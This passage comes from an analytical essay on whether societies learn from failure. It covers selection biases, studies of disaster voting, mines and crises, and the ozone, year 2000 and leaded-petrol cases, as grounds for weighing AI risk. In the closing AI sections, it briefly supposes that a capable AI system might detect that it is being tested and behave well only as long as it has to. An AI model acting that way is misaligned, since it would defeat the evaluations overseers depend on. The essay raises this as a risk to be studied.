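Another distortion makes the record look too good. No society can look back on a catastrophe that wiped it out. Imagine 1,000 civilisations that each face a 10% risk of extinction per decade. After a century about 350 would be left, and none of their historians would find an extinction in their own past. If the risk were 0.1% per decade, about 990 would be left, with the same clean record. So survivors can learn little from a clean record about how much danger they have been in. People are more likely to be alive to ask the question if the risk was low, but philosophers disagree about whether being alive is therefore evidence of low risk.

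Selecting for failures makes us overestimate how often people neglect ordinary problems, whereas survivorship bias makes us underestimate the risk of total catastrophe. The two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different estimates. For example, knowing that extinct societies can't record their own end doesn't correct an overestimate of how often hospitals ignore a cheap remedy. Records of near misses and partial disasters do survive, and they are a better guide to the risk of total catastrophe than the fact that none has happened yet.

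### How far the examples can be defended

Yudkowsky called the Japanese example cherry-picked. He noted that a defender of modesty would consider it an unfair test, because when a government does take an outsider's advice, respected economists will usually already support it. He didn't hide the selection, but disclosing it doesn't make the example more informative.

Choosing dramatic cases also introduces a bias that he did not mention. Some accounts of a failure exaggerate the damage and others understate it, so the most dramatic accounts tend to be exaggerated. His Japanese and fish-oil examples both looked less dramatic on closer inspection.

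Examples can still prove that something is possible. If someone insists that a central bank with so much at stake could not make an obvious mistake for years, a single well-documented case refutes them. That may be all Yudkowsky needs against people who trust every institution automatically. But proof of possibility is not enough for the argument about AI, which depends on a claim about frequency, that societies have generally performed poorly on easier problems. The *Book Review* on the Bayesian Investor blog describes Yudkowsky's book as starting from such a claim, about the base rate of harmful incentives in high-status institutions.

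Aaronson, who admired the book, complained that it never addresses whether its mechanisms are needed to explain more than a small minority of cases. His own estimate of how often a single stubborn official is to blame also comes from a selected sample, since he had no reason to fight the officials who helped him straight away.

Pessimists about AI can also answer that one failure is enough if a problem allows only one attempt. That is a good reason to take precautions even in the better society, since a 2% chance of extinction would be intolerable, but it doesn't mean we should expect failure. The rate still matters a great deal. If humanity faced ten independent problems of this kind, its chance of failing at least one would be 18% at the lower rate and over 99% at the higher one.

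But the reply does reveal a weakness in the optimists' evidence. Societies often solve a problem only after several failures, so a high rate of eventual success would be little comfort if the first response has to be good enough. For such problems, we would need to know how often people get it right the first time.

### Trusting one's own diagnosis

Anyone who lists failures must decide what counts as one, and this often means judging that the responsible experts are wrong. Yudkowsky thought that people are too reluctant to make that judgment. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017), which appeared at about the same time as his book, argued that they are too willing. Lewis wrote that on almost any question, your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other equally well-placed person. If two such people put the chance that a tree is an oak at 80% and 40%, and still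 disagree after sharing all their reasons, Lewis thinks both should settle on 60%. Larger groups do even better, since averaging ten estimates makes the typical error about three times smaller if people's errors are independent.

The dispute depends heavily on that independence, because bad incentives push everyone in an institution in the same direction. If half of the variance in people's errors comes from something they share, averaging ten estimates reduces the typical error by only about a quarter, and adding more people hardly helps. Lewis accepts that a consensus is worth less when people have not formed their views independently, but he asks anyone who dismisses the experts, "How are you better?" An amateur economist may have the same political biases as a professional, with less training. Even poor incentives seldom make experts worse than useless. A drug company wants good results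 whether or not its drug works, but good results are easier to get if it does.

Lewis also sees selection bias in the stories of outsiders who proved the experts wrong. These stories show modesty doing badly, but it does well whenever a maverick is wrong, which he thinks happens more often. Even the mavericks with the best reputations seem to him to be wrong most of the time, though they do better than chance, like venture capitalists who make their money from a few big successes. Some may just have been lucky. If 1,000 people each make five bold claims that have a 20% chance of being true, about 58 of them will be right at least three times. Alexander likewise compared Yudkowsky's case against modesty to an investment guide that recommends buying shares because Warren Buffett got rich that way.

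The comparison is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky reports some of his misses. He lost a $25 bet that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, and a meal-replacement drink he designed to control his weight did not work. He also advises readers to bet on their opinions, which would leave a record of their mistakes as well as successes.

He also makes fairly modest claims about what his readers can do. He thinks a person might substantially improve on civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, and about once a year might find something that works better for them than the standard advice. He expects readers to pick the right side in disputes between experts much more often.

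In *Why Be Contrarian?*, the economist Robin Hanson agreed that people can sometimes beat official advice for their own purposes. For example, drivers with satellite navigation can do better than the road signs, because the officials who place the signs often want to please residents who dislike traffic. But Hanson saw no good support for the claim that readers can pick the right side in a dispute between experts. To do that, a reader must judge their own reliability better than the experts judge theirs, and Yudkowsky offered no data showing that knowing about statistics or cognitive biases makes people better at this. Alexander also saw a regress here. If you trust yourself over an institution only when the institution is broken, you must also trust your judgement that it is broken, and then your judgement of that judgement.

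In a passage that Lewis quotes, even Scott Sumner, whose criticism of the Bank of Japan Yudkowsky adopted, says that if he were made dictator he should carry out the consensus policy and not his own. He still argues for his own theories because economics needs people to challenge the consensus. Lewis likewise argues that an outsider who suspects that experts have neglected something can have good reason to investigate, even while thinking that the experts are probably right.

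This removes part of the disagreement, because both sides can welcome the investigation. They still disagree about how often such suspicions are correct, which neither side has measured.

### Drawing a fair sample

One reader of Schubert's essay suggested collecting a representative sample of warnings and checking what became of them, but thought this would be hard. Researchers would have to choose the cases without regard to how they ended. They could list every warning that insiders gave in one year of a standing record, such as testimony to a parliament in 1990, and draw a random sample from the list.

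Many of the warnings would be false alarms, and the researchers would mistake these for successes if they counted every disaster that didn't happen. Specialists would therefore have to judge which dangers were real and which had an affordable remedy. Ideally they would do this without knowing the outcomes, although they would recognise the famous cases. The researchers would also need to decide in advance what counts as an adequate response, at what cost and by what date. They should record the first response separately from the eventual one, since only the first matters for a problem that allows no second attempt.

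If the true rate of neglect were 40%, an estimate based on a hundred real and fixable problems would fall within about ten percentage points of it 19 times out of 20. But an average over all problems would be weak evidence about AI. A forecaster would want the cases most like AI, in which rivals compete, the danger is hard to see and there may be no second chance. Yudkowsky doubts that such comparisons help much in new situations. The Bayesian Investor reviewer instead agrees with Philip Tetlock, who found in his forecasting research that the best forecasters look for comparable cases even when an event seems unique.

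If only twenty of the hundred problems resembled AI closely enough, and people had neglected eight of those, the plausible range for the share neglected would again run from about 19% to 64%. The sample would also miss any problem that insiders were afraid to mention in public. Researchers would need confidential surveys from the time, or archives that opened later, to find those.

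## Statistical studies: do voters, firms and governments learn from disaster?

Studies that count every case of one kind, whether it ended well or badly, are the closest substitute for a fair sample of problems. Researchers have done this for natural disasters, rocket launches, mine accidents and economic crises. Each study covers only one kind of danger, so they can't be used to estimate how often societies neglect problems in general. But they show what people change after a disaster, and sometimes how long the change lasts.

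### What voters reward

Floods and storms are a useful test because few people doubt that the danger is real. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared presidential election results in about 3,100 US counties from 1988 to 2004 with the federal disaster money each county received in the three years before each vote. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and hurricane planning. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings.

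Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. The same increase in preparedness spending had a slightly negative estimated effect, and even at the top of the margin of error, the party would have gained only about 0.1 points.

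Healy and Malhotra then estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. An extra 1% of preparedness spending over two election cycles, or $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar saved $7.37 in one four-year cycle. With later years included, and after allowing for interest and for the defences wearing out, the saving was about $15 per dollar. Yet from 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

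The $15 figure is uncertain. Given the study's margin of error, the saving in one cycle could plausibly be between about $1.60 and $13. The $15 figure is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and if officials had already picked the most urgent ones, the next project would save less. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* puts experts' estimates at $4 to $15. Even the low figures suggest that the government passed up a cheap improvement, and the voting results suggest that politicians had little reason to make it.

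Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters care about prevention. When they surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% wanted the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less on people's minds, found similar priorities.

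People may be more public-spirited in a survey than in a polling booth, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve measures devoted to disaster preparedness. Voters passed 82% of them, compared with 75% of all such referendums in a similar period. Eleven votes are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, and some followed a recent disaster. But voters would probably not have approved so many if they cared nothing for prevention.

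Both studies could be right about what they measured. Gilens and colleagues told people what each governor had spent, while real voters may never hear that a county has strengthened a levee. Voters also had little preparedness spending to hear about in the period Healy and Malhotra studied, when the federal government spent about $1 to $4 per person on it every three years. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If so, some politicians could win votes by publicising prevention but don't try, much as the men in Riyadh misjudged what their neighbours thought about women working.

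Healy and Malhotra have some evidence against this explanation. They found no sign that voters rewarded even the largest preparedness projects, which should have been the easiest to notice. They also found that voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals, and ignored collective relief such as clearing debris. Voters may prefer money for themselves, or they may just be more likely to notice a cheque. These two explanations call for different remedies, and neither study had data on what voters in each county had heard.

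### Rockets, mines and medicines

Companies may learn more easily than electorates, because an organisation that fails can change its own practices. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Madsen and Vinit Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They modelled each launch's chance of failure from the organisation's record and found that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success.

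The space shuttle illustrates the difference. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) describes a launch of the shuttle Atlantis in which a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, so NASA did little to investigate. When the shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, the same fault caused damage that destroyed it on its return to Earth and killed its crew of seven. NASA suspended flights, and a major investigation recommended 29 changes.

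The statistical evidence for learning from disaster is much less secure than the anecdotal evidence. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, showed that the usual test for learning from failure gives a positive result even on random data. They simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. When they ran the test on this data, past failures appeared to make the next attempt safer and past successes appeared to make it riskier.

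The reason is clear when the attempts are grouped by how many failures came before them. Each group except the last is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because only a failure starts a new group. So within a group, the failure always comes when the number of past successes is highest. In the test, this looks like evidence that success breeds failure. Each failure also starts a new run of successes, which looks like learning. Because of a second flaw, such patterns come out as statistically significant far more often than they should.

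Bennett and Snyder list the launch study among those that used this design, but they did not reanalyse its data, and they note that extra controls in some studies may reduce the problem. They examined liver transplants in the United States instead. The usual test showed strong learning from patients' deaths, but it showed about twice as much when they assigned the deaths at random. In a simpler test, a death within a day of surgery did not make the next patient at the same centre safer. That patient's risk of dying within a day, normally about 1%, was if anything higher. The judges who gave the paper the 2026 *Strategy Science* Best Paper Award said that the flaw had shaped the conclusions of an entire literature. Rocket makers may well learn from their failures, but the 2010 study is no longer good evidence that they do.

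*These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) examined fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. Madsen's university, BYU, reports that the data covered 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines. A fatal accident reduced the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% for two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident reduced the risk of a fatal one by only 7%, and only for a year.

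Madsen could not establish why the effect faded, but he pointed out that 37% of the industry's workers leave their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, only about a tenth of the miners who remembered an accident would still be at the mine five years later.

The 85% figure may rest on few accidents. Madsen says an average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years. If all mines were equally dangerous and nobody learned from accidents, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would have been followed by another at the same mine within two years. The real number must be higher because some mines are larger or more dangerous than others, but rare accidents are hard to study even with thousands of mines.

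*Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) followed American underground mines from 2000 to 2014 and found less learning from single deaths than from disasters. After a death, less severe accidents at the same mine fell by 14%, but severe ones did not change significantly, although inspectors spent more time there. Disasters that killed at least five people had a much larger effect on other mines in the same state. In the second year after a disaster, less severe accidents at those mines were down 18% and deaths were down 80%. Only a handful of such disasters occurred, so the estimates depend heavily on what happened in a few states.

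The extra safety reduced output per hour by 11%. Gowrisankaran and colleagues valued each life saved at $6.5 million and calculated that the lost production cost 2.5 times as much as the safety was worth. By their figures, the two would balance if a life were worth about $18 million. A mine that relaxes its precautions a few years after a disaster may therefore be making a defensible choice, not simply forgetting, though the miners who bear the risk might weigh the costs and benefits differently.

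Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that companies swing between safety and other goals because they cannot concentrate on both. They developed the idea from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on drug companies. UT Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* reports that 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Those companies then applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles linked to new clinical trials, but the change wore off. Haunschild and colleagues blame staff turnover, new executives, pressure from investors and the complacency that follows a long period without serious errors. They measured what companies paid attention to,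 so their results do not show whether patients became safer and then less safe.

### Which crises lead governments to reform

In Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition model, a government reforms when delay becomes too painful for one side. If that is right, severe crises should lead to reform more often than mild ones. Easterly and Drazen tested this in *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2001) by comparing countries' performance after crises of different kinds and depths. Credit Writedowns' *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* puts their sample at more than 150 countries and describes the results as mixed.

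Countries with extremely high inflation later did better than countries with moderately high inflation. The same was true of the black-market premium, which is how much more foreign currency costs on the street than at the official rate. Extreme figures tend to fall back towards the average, but that alone would not make the worst cases end up better than the moderate ones. Easterly and Drazen found no similar pattern for shrinking economies, large budget deficits or large current-account deficits, which arise when a country spends much more abroad than it earns there.

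Foreign aid may explain part of the difference, because donors gave less to countries with extreme inflation or black-market premiums. *Inflation's Children*, a 1996 study by Easterly and Michael Bruno, found a similar pattern among countries with debt crises. Those with low inflation received more aid and reformed less, perhaps because the aid made it easier to put off a painful decision.

The main weakness of Easterly and Drazen's test is that it looks at later economic performance, which can improve without reform. Fidrmuc and Mayes, in *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, cite later work by Pitlik and Wirth that looked at reform itself and similarly found that deep crises encouraged it, while moderate ones had little or no effect. If this also holds outside economics, a disaster that warns of worse ones may have to do a great deal of damage before governments respond.

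A crisis can also leave a government less able to act. In *Resolving Debt Overhang*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013) studied politics after financial crises in a large sample of countries. Voters moved towards the ideological extremes, and governing coalitions became weaker whether or not they had been in power when the crisis began. The published version calls the evidence that these changes block reform "less clear-cut". A country can also have the same kind of crisis repeatedly. By the paper's count, Argentina had 10 years of banking crisis, 19 of currency crisis and 21 of inflation crisis between 1975 and 2010.

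### Institutions that were ready

The political scientist Thomas Birkland has studied "focusing events", sudden and conspicuous disasters that draw attention to a neglected problem. The attention does not last. In a 2026 chapter on preparing for an AI crisis, the British policy institute Chatham House argues that governments can take advantage of it only if they already have the necessary institutions and plans. The chapter relies on a few chosen cases, so it can show how reform happens but not how often.

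Chatham House's main example of success is the response to the financial crisis of 2008. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, so their governments had similar reasons to cooperate, and officials understood how the trouble was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act quickly. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, replaced an existing forum. The crisis also led to the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Chatham House acknowledges that people still dispute how well the response worked, and that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

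This may explain how large reforms could follow a financial crisis even though, in Mian and colleagues' data, such crises weaken governments. Officials with emergency powers could take the first steps without waiting for a new political majority. But many of the same institutions were in place before 2008 and did not prevent the crisis, so institutions that can respond to a disaster may still fail to act on a warning.

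The second example is WannaCry, a program that spread through a known software flaw in May 2017, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. It affected over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Private companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre led the first response. The centre was new but had the expertise to coordinate the companies. An independent researcher stopped the spread the same evening by buying a web domain.

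Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks and gave cyber risks a place in its central emergency unit. Internationally, little changed, because no institution had the authority to act or a plan ready. Chatham House calls the attack avoidable and the remedy fairly simple. So WannaCry is an example of a country learning quickly from a failure, and also of institutions neglecting a known problem until it hurt them. (The COVID-19 pandemic, the chapter's third case, did far more harm and produced little lasting international reform.)

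### When failure teaches

Learning from failure seems to require four conditions. Failures must recur, because a lesson can fade within a few years, and people must notice them, as NASA largely failed to do with Atlantis. Somebody must survive with the means to act on the lesson, and people must agree on the cause. Schulze and colleagues say in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that earlier research had found learning where causes were clear and failures rare, but that it was uncertain what happens where causes are ambiguous and failures common. Some of that research may have the flaw that Bennett and Snyder found. No study has tested all four conditions together, though Argentina's record shows that repetition alone is not enough.

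American coal mining met these conditions over the long run. Gowrisankaran and colleagues report that the death rate among miners has fallen to about 4% of its 1900 level. More than 100,000 miners have died since then. An optimist can call this a success, but a pessimist can reply that learning about advanced AI in the same way would be too dangerous.

A pessimist could argue that AI may meet none of the conditions. The worst accident might leave nobody to learn from it. Developers may hide smaller accidents or fail to recognise them, and experts may disagree about why a system behaved as it did. A remedy that works for one system may not work for its successor a few months later. The studies of economic crises also suggest that an accident mild enough to recover from easily may be too mild to change policy.

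Critics can answer that developers can already learn from AI failures. The security incidents of 2026 were public and survivable, and developers and outside evaluators traced many of their causes. Developers can also provoke failures in tests and repeat them as often as they like, which a mine owner cannot do. Because they release new systems often, they get many chances to apply what they have learned.

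The disagreement depends partly on whether small AI failures have the same causes as large ones would. The Atlantis incident was a useful warning because the same fault later destroyed Columbia. Developers may learn to test more carefully after a minor security breach caused by careless testing, but they may learn little from it about a system capable enough to behave well only for as long as it has to.

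It also depends on whether developers treat a near miss as a failure. If Madsen's estimates are roughly right, minor accidents did little to help mines prevent fatal ones, and even what mines learned from a death was lost in about five years. One would therefore have to judge whether an AI company has learned from an incident by checking whether its new precautions are still in force several generations of systems later, after some of the staff who remember the incident have left.

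## Historical comparison: foreseen problems that were fixed, late or in time

Experts warned about damage to the ozone layer, the year 2000 computer fault and leaded petrol before the worst had happened. Governments agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer 13 years after the first warning, and most organisations repaired their computers in time. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for almost a century after doctors first objected to it. These cases are also a selected sample. All three problems are famous and were eventually fixed, so we can't use them to estimate how often societies deal with the dangers they foresee. They are more useful for asking why some fixes take much longer than others.

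### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Manufacturers attacked the theory. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were harmful.

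The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses of CFCs kept growing, and around 1980 DuPont cut back its search for substitutes because it no longer expected strict rules. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. DuPont endorsed international limits the next year, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had agreed on the cause of the Antarctic loss.

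The first version of the treaty was too weak to stop chlorine from building up. It required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. But governments kept tightening it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett counts seven adjustments and amendments in the first 11 years, by which time it was clear that the ozone layer would be protected. Governments could recover from a poor first attempt because the damage was gradual and mostly reversible.

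Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. The ozone hole still varies a lot with the weather. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, and estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if these chemicals were still at their levels in the year 2000.

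Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals are therefore a better measure of progress than the size of the hole in any single year. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that these levels have fallen by about a third over Antarctica since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

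The treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products may slow the ozone layer's recovery. Negotiators did not limit this use because they expected that little would leak and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study that found this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% of the chemicals leak, compared with the 0.5% negotiators had assumed. At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery over the mid-latitudes by about seven years.

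### How the trade ban changed the payoffs

A country that kept using CFCs would save money and still benefit from everyone else's restraint, so protecting the ozone layer looked like a typical free-rider problem. Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol changed this by banning trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in products that contain them. A country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers. Members also had a selfish reason to enforce the ban, since otherwise CFC production could move abroad. The threat of the ban was enough that members never had to use it.

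The model in Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, shows how this works. Suppose there are ten countries. Each one that gives up CFCs provides a benefit worth 2 to every country, including itself, while a country that keeps them saves 5. Those are the values from their experiment. Suppose also that trade with each other country is worth 2, and that a ban would stop all trade between members and non-members, although the real ban covered only some goods.

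| Other countries that have joined | Join (no ban) | Stay out (no ban) | Join (with ban) | Stay out (with ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 23 | 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 26 | 29 | 14 | 23 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 | 22 | 23 |
| 6 | 32 | 35 | 26 | 23 |
| 9 | 38 | 41 | 38 | 23 |

Without the ban, a country's payoff is always 3 higher if it stays out. The ban makes joining the better choice once six others have joined, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes. Either every country joins and gets 38, or none joins and each gets 23.

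Adopting the ban is risky if too few countries join. Three countries that adopted it alone would get only 10 each. Negotiators reduced this risk by requiring at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, to ratify the Montreal Protocol before it took effect. In the example, a treaty that starts with seven members gives each of them 26, and no country loses by signing early.

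Barrett and Dannenberg tested both approaches in the laboratory. When linking trade to the public good required a majority large enough to reach the tipping point, groups tried it less often than when a single player's vote was enough, but they were more likely to coordinate and did better overall.

The treaty itself also provides some evidence. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used the dates on which countries ratified it to estimate how they influenced each other. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, he found that early members led others to join because of the trade restriction. The finding depends on his model of why governments ratify when they do, since the dates alone can't show their motives.

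A sceptic could say that the ozone problem was easy. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists several advantages: people could understand the harm, scientists agreed, reasonable substitutes existed, and the benefits were so large that some influential countries had reason to act alone. An American government analysis from the late 1980s estimated that acting alone would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits. A country in that position does not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it gains by acting even if no other country does.

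Barrett accepts that conditions were "unusually favourable". The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, and the treaty created a market for these as it closed the market for CFCs. But he thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight. The favourable conditions explain why rich countries started, but they are a weaker explanation of why nearly 200 countries followed. Poorer countries had more time to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by rich countries covered their costs. It had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

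The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, lacked this kind of enforcement. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%, but it could cancel out this penalty by demanding a more generous limit for that period before agreeing to join. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30% above its target. Cutting greenhouse gases is also much more expensive than replacing CFCs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trade ban.

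### The year 2000 computer fault

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save scarce memory, which meant that many systems would read 2000 as 1900. In the early 1990s, a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota received an invitation to kindergarten after a computer made a similar mistake. Programmers had warned about the fault for years, but most organisations started serious repairs only in the second half of the 1990s. The research firm Gartner forecast that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion.

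Very little went wrong on the day. The United States lost some of its spy-satellite data for a few days because of a faulty repair. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May.

People still disagree about whether the work was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued that much of it was wasted, because countries that did little, such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, had no more serious trouble than those that spent heavily. Many small businesses and schools in richer countries also did little and had few problems. On this view, most organisations should have checked their critical systems and waited to see what else broke.

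Defenders of the repairs reply that some of these countries depended less on computers, and that all of them benefited from work done elsewhere. A software company that corrected a program for its American customers also corrected it for its Italian ones, and late starters could use tools that others had already paid for. The comparison between countries is therefore good evidence that the last billions spent achieved little, but much weaker evidence about the first billions, because no country went without the shared repairs. The case for the early work rests mainly on tests in which engineers set systems' clocks forward and found real faults.

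Overspending would not be surprising. A manager would have been blamed if her payroll system had failed in January 2000, but not for one unnecessary check. These lopsided incentives favoured precaution, whereas in the earlier example they led the medical official to reject a good treatment.

The fault also posed only a small collective action problem, because a company that repaired its own systems got most of the benefit itself, whatever its competitors did. Everyone knew the deadline, and no one could postpone it. Governments mostly had to help information spread. American regulators made listed companies disclose their preparations, and a 1998 law gave companies that shared what they knew protection from some lawsuits.

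### Leaded petrol

In 1921, the General Motors engineer Thomas Midgley discovered that a lead compound prevented engine knock, in which fuel burns too early and wastes power. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and public health scientists objected at once. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive.

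Sales of the lead additive stopped while a government committee investigated. The committee had only seven months, and in 1926 it reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that harm might appear after longer exposure, and asked the government to pay for further research. The government did not, so for about forty years most of the research came from a laboratory funded by the industry. Its head, Robert Kehoe, was a doctor who also advised the additive's manufacturer. He argued that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level, and that critics had to prove otherwise before anyone restricted the additive.

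The geochemist Clair Patterson had noticed lead contamination everywhere while measuring the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that modern Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead, and that Kehoe's school had mistaken a common level for a natural one. Patterson lost research funding. In 1979, the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests.

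American regulators had begun to act before then, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars had from 1975 to reduce smog. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37% as sales of leaded petrol declined. The parallel decline made it much harder to claim that the lead came from other sources.

Other governments acted one at a time. Japan finished phasing out leaded petrol in the 1980s, the United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996, and most of sub-Saharan Africa had stopped selling it by 2006. Makers of the lead additive kept looking for buyers, and in 2010 the chemical company Innospec admitted bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than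 1.2 million early deaths a year.

### Why lead took so long

| | Ozone layer | Year 2000 fault | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fix | Small compared with the benefits | Perhaps $300–600 billion | A cent or two per litre |
| Number of actors | A few big producers, but nearly 200 countries | Millions, each able to repair its own systems | A few additive makers, many refineries and governments |
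| Substitutes | Affordable, and sold by the same companies | Corrected software | Ethanol, known by the 1920s; better refining later |
| Visibility of harm | Clear after 1985 | Fixed date, and faults that tests could reveal | Slow, widespread and easy to dispute |
| Who could enforce | Members, through trade | Owners, customers and regulators | Each government at home |

Countries can be slow to fix a known problem even when they would gain by moving first. Most of the harm from leaded petrol falls near the cars that burn it, so a country that banned it without waiting for others got most of the benefit, and the fix was cheap. Yet leaded petrol took longer to deal with than CFCs, which required worldwide cooperation but were covered by a treaty within 13 years of the first warning that they could damage the ozone layer.

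The difference between CFCs and lead seems to lie mostly in who produced the evidence. CFC makers disputed the theory of ozone depletion, but they did not control atmospheric research, and government and university scientists could measure ozone for themselves. Lead producers paid for most of the research that could have counted against them. In Yudkowsky's terms, knowledge about lead failed to reach the people making decisions, a problem that a treaty would have done little to fix.

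These three cases can't show which of the features matters most, because they differ in all five. Adding climate change would make the record look worse. Barrett recalls that a 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in global carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but by 2004 emissions had risen by 32%. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target on their own, and none did.

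### AI on the same measures

Slowing AI down would probably cost more than any of these fixes. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas a company that sells only AI would be holding back its whole business. A pessimist would add that the cost rises as systems become more useful. An optimist would answer that most of the benefits would be delayed rather than lost, and that a company keeps its position if its rivals slow down too.

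The small number of actors is more encouraging, at least for now. A handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, and they depend on advanced chips that very few factories can make. The industry is about as concentrated as CFC production was. But the number of CFC producers did not grow as the technology improved, whereas AI methods and models spread. In a few years, many others may be able to build systems that only a few companies can build today, and restraint by today's leaders would then no longer be enough.

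A substitute for a dangerous AI system would have to do the same work and be demonstrably safer. Optimists can point to narrower systems that already do valuable work, or to the same systems released later after more testing. Today's developers might also profit from strict safety rules, as CFC makers profited from selling replacements. Pessimists doubt that anyone yet knows how to build a highly capable system and show that it is safe. They can also point out that hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to amend the ozone treaty in 2016 to reduce them.

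On visibility, the optimist's best comparison is with the year 2000 fault, because developers can test AI systems before release. But a capable AI system might detect that it is being tested, unlike a computer whose clock an engineer has set forward. There is also no fixed date to prepare for. The pessimist's best comparison is with lead, because AI companies control access to their systems and do much of the research on their dangers. The resemblance is partial, since Kehoe denied the danger of lead, while several heads of AI companies have publicly warned about AI. The lead case suggests publicly funding research and giving access to scientists whom the companies do not pay, which would cost little compared with a slowdown.

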